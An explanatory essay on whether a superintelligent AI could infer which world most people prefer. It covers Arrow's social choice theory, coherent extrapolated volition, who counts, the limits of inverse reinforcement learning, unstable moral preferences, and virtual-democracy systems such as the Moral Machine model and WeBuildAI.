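# Can a superintelligent AI work out which world most people prefer? Inference, majority rule and the problems of aggregation

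## The question and the ideas it needs

One proposal for directing a superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of reasoning, is to have it work out what most people want and act on that. In its simplest form, the AI takes any two ways the world could be, infers which one more people would prefer, and steers events towards it. The AI infers these preferences from whatever it can learn about people, such as what they choose and say, without holding a vote. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. Much of the theory behind the proposal comes from social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how a group can turn its members' differing views into one decision.

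The idea is a special case of a common assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses that tend to go together in the field, including that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Most of the difficulty is in the aggregation, because there are many ways to combine the same preferences and they can lead to different worlds.

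### Worlds, preferences and ballots

A world state is a complete description of how things could be, in every respect that anyone cares about. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this a social state in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). His description included the goods each person has, the labour each person does, municipal services, diplomacy and "the erection of statues to famous men". Arrow assumed that every person can rank all conceivable social states, and he set no limit on the grounds for the ranking, so a preference between worlds can cover much more than a person's own comfort. One person might rank worlds by how rich she is compared with her neighbours, and another by how equal everyone's income is.

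Suppose five people compare three worlds that differ only in whether one valley has a dam, a park or farms. Three of the five rank the dam first, the park second and the farms third. The other two rank the park first, the farms second and the dam third.

These rankings are ordinal preferences, which show which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The list of all five rankings is the preference profile. Cardinal preferences also include strength. A utility function assigns numbers to the options, with higher numbers for preferred ones. If only the order matters, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. For cardinal preferences, the gaps between the numbers must also show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose each of the three dam supporters gives the dam 10, the park 9 and the farms 0, while each of the other two people gives the park 10, the farms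 5 and the dam 0. The dam supporters would then hardly mind getting the park, while the other two would mind the dam very much. But comparing one person's gap with another's requires a common scale, and Arrow assumed in his paper that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one collective ranking or choice. Hammond writes in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* that the main question of social choice theory is how the choice of a social state "should depend on the profile of individual preferences". Three rules applied to the valley show how much the outcome depends on the rule used.

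The majority relation is the set of facts of the form "more than half prefer x to y", one for each pair of options. In the valley, three people to two prefer the dam to the park, three to two prefer the dam to the farms, and all five prefer the park to the farms. The AI in the proposal is trying to learn these facts. A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet, is an option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time. Here it is the dam. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a slightly looser definition, which also allows ties.) The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and adds the points. Both the Borda count and the sum of utilities select the park.

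| | Dam | Park | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on three ballots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Place on two ballots | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Majorities won against the other two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Total utility | 30 | 47 | 10 |

There is a good reason to give majorities a special claim when the choice is between exactly two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The rule must handle every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike, and a change of votes towards an option must never count against that option and must break a tie in its favour. The proposal compares worlds two at a time, so May's theorem suits each single comparison well. With three or more worlds, however, the comparisons may not fit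 together. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is called a majority cycle, and then there may be no Condorcet winner to steer towards.

Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, defend choosing the Condorcet winner where one exists. They argue that for elections this does better than plurality, runoff and ranked-choice voting because the majority's choice prevails, a compromise candidate can beat two opposing extremes, and a third candidate who is not a serious contender does not affect the contest between the two who are. Their comparison does not include the Borda count. In the valley example, the compromise loses to the Condorcet winner. The dam, which two people in five rank last, beats a park that nobody ranks below second.

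### Why nobody can simply ask

Arrow pointed out that if a person's preferences are consistent, her whole ranking can be worked out from what she would choose from every pair of options. So a very long questionnaire could in principle reveal her ranking, but its length would be a problem.

If worlds are described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a dam in the valley or whether the working week is shorter than four days, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible worlds, because each feature doubles the number. The number of pairs among n worlds is n(n − 1)/2, which here is 549,755,289,600, or about 550 billion. A person who compared one pair a second without stopping would take roughly 17,400 years to finish.

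If a person's preferences are consistent and she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z, so she doesn't have to be asked about every pair. An efficient sorting procedure could extract her full ranking from about 20 million questions. Even so, every person on Earth would have to spend more than seven months answering without sleep. Ten more features would multiply the number of worlds by a thousand, and a real world state has vastly more than 30 features. Any workable version of the proposal therefore has to predict nearly all of the judgments it uses.

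Even a short questionnaire might mislead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave a talk at the institute's 2017 conference on the theme that "we need a way to figure out what humanity wants". In the published text, Tallinn gives two reasons why we cannot just poll people: what they say they value differs from what they actually value, and their values keep changing. Tallinn proposed designing open mechanisms, hard to game or corrupt, for collecting global opinion about what a good future looks like, and hoped that such a mechanism would in time become something "that can safely guide a superhuman AI".

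### Where the proposal comes from

The older and more ambitious source is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not help him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition. CEV extends the idea to everyone by having the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree.

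CEV differs from the majority proposal both in using idealised preferences and in how it weighs agreement. Yudkowsky writes that coherence, the agreement the AI needs before it acts, is "not a simple question of a majority vote". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Stopping something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, for example, but they might not agree about pizza toppings.

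The 2004 essay is less settled on this than those passages suggest. Yudkowsky treats the rules about coherence as optional, because CEV is meant only as a starting procedure whose main job is to find out what procedure people would want next. When a questioner presses him on inalienable rights, he accepts that a majority of extrapolated humanity that did not recognise such a right might win. CEV leaves its aggregation rule partly open, and majority rule is one option.

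Thomas Cederborg (2025) named the majoritarian version "Condorcet AI" in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. The term covers any powerful AI that bases its decisions on what billions of extrapolated humans want and picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Cederborg also allows a variant in which the options are lotteries over outcomes, but objects to Condorcet AI because of what a narrow majority could do to everyone else.

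### Who counts

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, doubts that CEV can keep programmers from imposing their own values, although its supporters often present it as a way to do so. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says that anyone who builds an AI to follow society's views has to decide three things: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The method of measurement matters. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which the estimated annual discount rates ran from −6% to infinity.

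Baum argues that the designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because any process that might settle them must start with some answer to them. For example, in the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The valley shows how much standing can matter. If we add two children who both rank the park first, the farms second and the dam third, a majority of four to three prefers the park to the dam. Everyone still prefers the park to the farms, so the Condorcet winner changes from the dam to the park, although no one has changed their mind. Putting the children's standing to a vote wouldn't help. If people vote for the electorate that gives the outcome they prefer for the valley, the original five exclude the children by three to two and the full seven include them by four to three, so each electorate votes to keep its own membership.

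Children are one of Baum's hard cases. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and the usual reason for not letting children vote is that they lack the capacity to judge candidates. That reason is weaker when an AI infers preferences, because nobody has to cast a vote. Infants raise a different problem. Yudkowsky suspects that extrapolating a six-month-old's own wishes, with no input from anyone else, might produce a strange super-infant and never an adult, because only the baby's parents expect it to grow into an adult.

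Whether future people count matters much more. Baum notes that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a few billion years, so people not yet born could vastly outnumber the living, who tend to discount their interests. No one can survey or observe future people, so someone alive now would have to speak for them. Who they will be may also depend on the outcome. Baum's example is posthumans, people altered by technology well beyond present human limits. Most humans today might prefer that posthumans never exist, so their existence could depend on whether the designers gave them standing beforehand. If sophisticated AIs also deserved standing, anyone could copy them until they outvoted all living creatures combined.

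People disagree about whether animals need standing at all. Baum imagines factory farms run by robots that learned their values only from humans, and thinks they could continue or worsen the cruelty. Arbital defends limiting CEV to living humans for three reasons: if caring about animals is right, people's extrapolated wishes will include it; animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very odd; and a vegan can use her share of influence to protect them. On this view, even a small, strongly opposed minority would probably be able to prevent cruelty that hardly anyone else much wants. That may be true under CEV, which takes strength of feeling into account. But an AI that only counted how many people preferred each outcome would not give a passionate 10% that power, so this defence does not apply to the majority version of the proposal.

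Arbital's broader argument is that "the people who are still alive" is a natural line on which everyone could agree. A commenter on the same page is unconvinced and lists alternatives that someone could also argue for: equal weight for every creature with wishes to extrapolate, weight by present influence, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, or weight for the people of future generations. On the site accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Aligned to whom?* describes CEV as an attempt to be fair to everyone, but acknowledges "endless potential" for argument about the principles involved. As Baum also says, the question of whom to count is not unique to majority rule. A designer who programmed in a fixed moral theory would still have to decide whether it covered animals and the unborn.

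A related choice is which of each person's preferences to count. Some concern other people's lives, and many would say that these are none of the holder's business. Arrow observed that the formalism does not distinguish a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land from his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Deciding which of the two should count is a value judgment.

### Knowing the preferences and getting an answer

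Once the designers have settled whose preferences count, two questions remain: can an AI know what all those people prefer, and if it did, would their preferences determine a single world?

There is some reason for optimism that an AI could know roughly how many people would agree to a proposition. Yudkowsky suggested that a population might be easier to predict than a person, so that an AI unable to predict what any individual would conclude might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree. That forecast would be more than precise enough to identify a majority, but an equally precise forecast of 48% to 52% would not be, so the accuracy an AI needs depends on how closely people are divided.

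Better prediction does not help answer the second question. We know exactly what each of the five people in the valley wants, and how strongly, yet the dam and the park each have a reasonable claim to be what the group prefers. Arrow's paper addressed only this problem. He took individual tastes as known and asked whether any acceptable procedure could turn them into a consistent collective ranking.

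## Inferring one person's preferences from what they do and say

Arrow could take each person's tastes as known, but an AI would have to work them out from evidence. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores what happens, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and trains a system to behave in ways that score highly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse method to a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had been developing closely related mathematics independently since the 1980s.

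### From behaviour to a utility function

To infer what a commuter cares about when she picks a route, an AI needs a record of the situations she was in and what she did in each, a model of where each action would have led, and an assumption about how people act on what they want. The AI then tries a reward function, calculates how someone with those wants would have behaved, and compares the result with the record. It adjusts the reward function and repeats until the fit stops improving.

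The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes but makes bigger mistakes rarer. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the utility she expects from c and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best. With two options x and y, the odds of choosing x are exp(β × [U(x) − U(y)]) to one. So if a woman votes for a dam over a park in nine out of ten similar referendums, the odds are nine to one, and β × [U(dam) − U(park)] is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. We can't tell from her votes whether she values the dam 2.2 points more and has a β of 1, or values it only 1.1 points more and has a β of 2.

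The method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and co-authors fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Unlike a simple record of habits, a reward function can also predict behaviour in conditions that have never occurred. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little evidence of what Danes would do under a low one. Gillingham and co-authors inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to calculate what would happen under other taxes. An AI comparing possible worlds would have the same lack of evidence about nearly all of them.

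But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a woman who lives in the city could move to the coast, and each year counts 0.9 times as much to her as the year before. Take any reward function that explains her choices. Add 9 points in the year she moves to the coast, subtract 1 for each later year she stays there, and subtract 10 in the year she moves back. After discounting, these changes add up to zero however long she stays, so she would behave exactly as before. For someone who already lives on the coast, though, they add up to −10. The two reward functions predict the same choices but assign different values to living on the coast.

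*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to an arbitrary quantity attached to each state. This is a difficulty for a proposal that depends on how people rank states. But more varied evidence can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and co-authors that the rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, by watching the same person in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different consequences.

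### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

Varied evidence doesn't help if we also have to infer how a person makes mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions, with all its biases and limits. An observer sees only the actions. Here are three explanations of why a woman might always support the dam over the park.

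| Explanation | Value of dam | Value of park | How she chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the dam and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Dam |
| Wants the park and chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Takes what she values less | Dam |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the dam whatever she values | Dam |

Watching her make other choices won't separate the first two explanations, because any action that is best for someone with one set of values is worst for someone with the opposite values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly the behaviour observed.

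Because of this, an AI that acts on its guess could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, if every reward function remains possible, no course of action is safe. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible under any course of action and any reward function.

We could try to reject the second and third explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists do when choosing among the endless theories that fit any set of data, but this gives us little reason to choose the first explanation over the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. On this measure, the first two are about equally simple, because a program can convert one into the other by adding two minus signs, one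 to the values and one to the planner.

The third explanation may be simpler than the truth. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "She wants nothing and does this" adds almost nothing to that description, while a realistic explanation has to add a lot, including how strongly each bias affects her and when. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate their preferences from effects like these.

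This last step is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proved. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and the results require one in which basic operations such as negation are short. But even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, so a simplicity rule isn't much use for inferring them.

### What greater intelligence adds

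The proof already assumes that the AI predicts the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation, including what she would say if asked. A more intelligent AI's better predictions therefore wouldn't change the result.

An AI could also examine how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense either way, though the motives are opposites. An AI that could follow her reasoning might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. To do that from a brain scan, it would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards, which is a further problem of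 interpretation.

A superintelligent AI could still understand why people pull their hands away from hot stoves. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. An AI could learn in great detail which assumptions people use. But observation alone would not lead it to use the same ones when deciding what to do for people, so its designers have to build that in.

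### What the designers could assume

The weakest assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute, is that people do at least as well as chance at getting what they want. In the Boltzmann formula, this means that β can't be negative. That rules out a β of −1, for example, at which the nine votes out of ten for the dam would imply that the woman valued the park 2.2 points more.

People's mistakes are often systematic, but the Boltzmann formula treats them as random, so the more often someone makes the same mistake, the more the formula counts it as a preference. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever Doritos are available. He might prefer healthier food but give in out of habit. The chapter also cites evidence that doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire.

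*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β wherever a bias is likely to distort people's answers, so that those answers count for less. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models rather than people, estimates preferences and decision errors together, so that uncertainty about the errors carries over into the estimated preferences. Both methods need someone to decide in advance where errors are likely or what form they can take. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that any list of known biases might omit important ones. Rawat and Rust reviewed economics and machine learning and found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

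Sometimes we can be confident about what people want, and then we can infer their mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and co-authors, who assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred from where they chose to serve what they believed about their chances of winning. Anderson and co-authors concluded that distorted beliefs explained the suboptimal serving. But their method depended on knowing the goal, and nobody can assume in advance what a person wants from a whole world.

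The assumption about rationality also affects how much of a person's ranking an AI can recover. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a person trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which option is best for her but can't reliably learn how she values the others. If we also assume that her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and that her own estimates of the rewards become accurate, the observer can recover the values of all the options up to a constant. Majority comparisons require more than each person's best option. In the valley example, knowing that two people put the park first doesn't tell us whether they prefer the farms or the dam.

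*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies biased perception by modelling a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 60% of the time, so the user will behave just like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60% of the time. The paper proves that the observer can't tell the two apart, however many choices it sees. In simulations, algorithms that tried to do so from as many as 800 choices were right half the time, no better than chance.

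An observer can detect some biases by intervening. For example, a user with confirmation bias discounts failures of an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, she keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In the simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two groups' choices by 90%, on a scale where 100% means no overlap. A version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds. The test can fail for the kind of fixed misperception described in the previous paragraph.

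Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users, not people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. Their result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because an experiment can reveal which of several specified biases a person has only if the researchers already assume that the person is trying to succeed.

### Asking people about their own mistakes

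Even if the man with the Doritos says he wishes he ate fewer of them, that may not settle what he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgments of their own rationality are unstable too. They cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, that people overlook their own biases, and that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In one experiment, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

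This shows that self-assessment is unreliable in borderline cases, but not that it is useless. An AI that assumed people were usually right about their own mistakes would avoid the absurd conclusion that they want the opposite of everything they pursue. It would have more trouble with a man who regrets the Doritos on Monday morning and defends them on Friday night, because its designers would have to specify which of his judgments to trust.

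Armstrong later proposed a scheme for combining such conflicting evidence. It starts with partial preferences, which are mental comparisons a person makes between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Some are about the world, and some are about the kind of person she wants to be. Others, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, are about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about money. The scheme combines all of these into one utility function for that person at that time. A standard procedure sets the initial weights, and her meta-preferences can change them only in specified ways. Without a limit of this kind, a wish for simple values could keep strengthening itself, because it is itself a simple value.

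The scheme rightly allows for conflicts among one person's wishes, but this creates an aggregation problem even for a single person. Two reasonable ways of weighting her partial preferences could rank two worlds differently, and it's unclear what would show that one weighting was right. To rank every possible world, the scheme also has to extend her wishes to situations she has never imagined. For example, someone who values happy experiences may not know which unfamiliar beings could have them. Armstrong accepts that current machine learning can't solve that problem.

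Armstrong's defence is that an approximate answer could still prevent disasters. An AI that ended all human contact because contact is sometimes painful would be going against wishes that nearly everyone has, and a very intelligent AI should be able to see that as easily as we can. This is plausible for extreme cases, but a majority comparison between two fairly good worlds needs more precision, because the outcome could depend on exactly how the AI weighted the wishes of people who were torn. Armstrong gave this route to safe AI a chance of 10% or somewhat more.

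### Whether there is a preference to find

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference may not exist until someone has to make up their mind. This challenges our assumption so far that each person already has a preference to find. The experiment with social security numbers is some evidence for the paper's view, because an irrelevant number shouldn't have changed what people would pay for a box of chocolates if they already had a fixed price in mind.

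Moral choices are also less stable than surveys usually assume. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most questions used randomly generated patients, but six appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeated questions harder to recognise. The researchers chose three that they expected nearly everyone to agree on and three that they expected to divide people. They analysed the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who had given at least 300 answers.

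In the second study, people gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the easy questions, but only 86–88% of the time on the divisive ones (the lowest possible figure is 50%). Only five of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time. On the divisive questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't changing their answers out of carelessness. Their answers were also less stable when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores.

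Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the mismatch comes from training each model on few answers. To allow for this, the researchers invented a respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and the predictions of models trained on that respondent's sessions matched 88.6% of the time. So real people's answers seem to vary from day to day, but less than answers vary between people.

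The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims might also reasonably choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line, and people's answers to them are the least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) looks at methods that try to learn faster by choosing informative questions, and concludes that how well they work depends partly on how much people's answers vary.

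Such wavering can change which option wins, even among billions of people, if the larger side wavers more often. If both sides waver equally often, and less than half the time, the larger side still wins. But suppose 52% usually prefer x and give the other answer 20% of the time, while the 48% who usually prefer y waver only 10% of the time. On any given day, about 46% will choose x (0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.1), so y will win. An AI could know these figures exactly and still not know whether to count people's usual answers or the ones they give that day.

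A person may neither prefer one of two options nor think them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that real preferences can be incomplete in this way, because people may hold values that they have no common scale for. Suppose a woman gives the dam 8 for income and 2 for landscape, and gives the park 4 and 9. If she has no way to weigh income against landscape, she doesn't rank either above the other. This is different from thinking they are equally good. If the dam's income score rose to 9, someone who had thought them exactly equal would now prefer the dam, but she might still have no preference.

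If she were forced to choose but might as easily have chosen the other world, her choice would tell us little about how she ranks the two. The paper suggests representing such cases with several separate scores, or with a range instead of a single number, so that an AI can record that a comparison has no answer. An AI that has to give each world one number will supply an answer that comes from its own model and not from her.

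Gaps like this also affect the count. Suppose 40% of people prefer x to y, 30% prefer y to x, and 30% have no preference between them. Neither world has the support of more than half the population, but x wins by four to three among those with a preference. Better prediction wouldn't settle which count to use, because the remaining 30% have no preference to find.

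## Predicting votes that nobody has cast

Once an AI has a rough model of what a person wants, it can estimate how she would judge an option she has never seen. If it does this for everyone, it can hold an election using predicted votes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this virtual democracy. Each person compares some example options, and a learning algorithm fits a model to her answers. When a new decision comes up, the models predict how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

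The two systems described below use the same model of a person. It represents an option by a list of features, x, and a person by a list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature. Her average utility for the option is β·x, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. Whenever she compares two options, her utility for each varies randomly around its average, following a normal distribution with a variance of ½. The probability that she picks x over z is then Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with the Boltzmann formula, bigger mistakes are rarer. The algorithm looks for the weights that make her recorded answers most probable.

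The earlier scores for income and landscape were 8 and 2 for the dam, and 4 and 9 for the park. Suppose another woman's answers to other questions imply a weight of 2 on income and 1 on landscape. The dam then gets 18 and the park 17, so the model predicts that she would pick the dam about 84% of the time. Suppose someone then proposes a smaller reservoir with footpaths, which scores 7 for income and 6 for landscape. It gets 20, and the model predicts that she would choose it over the dam about 98% of the time, although she has never heard of it.

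### One average voter from 1.3 million people

The largest attempt used data from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must harm one of two groups. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons to fit a separate model to each of 1,303,778 people. The 23 features included whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 kinds of character, such as a female doctor or a dog.

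Running 1.3 million models would take too long for a car in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged them into one by averaging everyone's weights. They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters with a single model of this kind. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will put the option with the highest average utility first or tied for first. The Borda count meets these conditions, and so do several rules that always elect a Condorcet winner.

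Averaging the models settles the disagreement between rules in the valley example before any rule is applied. With the utilities given earlier, the five people's averages are 6 for the dam, 9.4 for the park and 2 for the farms. A single voter with those averages would choose the park over the dam more than 99.9% of the time, although three of the five people prefer the dam. Merging the models adds up strengths of preference, even though nobody openly decided to do that. It also gives extra influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent answers produce larger weights.

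To measure what the merging lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the merged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But both choices come from fitted models, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

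The individual models are also unreliable, because each one's 23 weights are estimated from about 14 answers. In simulations with invented voters and only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. With 20 features and 30 answers, the figure was only 74.6%. Kim and co-authors later improved predictions on the Moral Machine data by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help to estimate each person's weights.

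Merging may have lost so little because the voters mostly agreed. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining people's preferences on three real datasets, including Moral Machine. People's weights were fairly similar in all three, and every method gave each group at least its proportional share of agreement. The methods' results diverged only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more.

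Baharav and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary average of people's weights with an "angular mean". This treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to all of them. Suppose 60% of people have one set of weights and 40% have the exact opposite. The ordinary average points the same way as the majority, so the minority loses every comparison. The angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority and 108 from the minority. If the options' features are spread evenly in all directions, the majority agrees with the result of 60% of comparisons and the minority with 40%.

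Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share over a long run of decisions. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this within each batch of options. A long-run guarantee is useful to a charity that makes a hundred similar decisions a day. But an AI that picks one world for everyone makes a single decision, and a 40% minority can't get a proportional share of it unless the decision can be split into many smaller ones.

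### Twenty-three people and a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers and passes it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a virtual democracy to recommend recipients instead. It has 23 voters: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

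Each voter compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. Fifteen also wrote their own scoring rules, looked at where their rule and the learned model disagreed, and chose whichever they felt represented them better. Ten of the fifteen chose the learned model.

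Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, report that the models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly after roughly 100 answers per person. *WeBuildAI* reports lower accuracy for 14 people, each tested on 50 new comparisons. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% and averaged about 83%, while the hand-written rules averaged about 78%.

Participants cared about more than accuracy. A shelter director chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow principles and didn't trust his case-by-case reactions. A staff member put more weight on poverty and income when she wrote a rule, and more on travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She chose the learned model. An AI that observed only their answers to comparisons couldn't have known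 that the two wanted those answers treated differently.

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers chose it partly because it withstands prediction errors well, as a later section explains. The votes are weighted by role, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. On average, they gave 46% of the influence to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each member of staff therefore has about 15% of the votes, and each donor less than 2%. The people who eat the food have no models, so staff at the recipient organisations stood in for them.

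Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, and the food would have gone to poorer areas. This is good evidence that the system makes sensible recommendations, but it doesn't show that the 23 people would have voted for them. In the design the researchers tested, a dispatcher still makes the final choice from the system's top twelve recommendations, and nearly all the participants were glad of that.

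### Asking a sample

Modelling every person may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find the winning option. An option's Borda score is the total number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to estimate the ranking by sampling. A randomly chosen person picks the option she prefers from a random pair, and that option gets a point. After enough repetitions, the points approximate the true Borda ranking.

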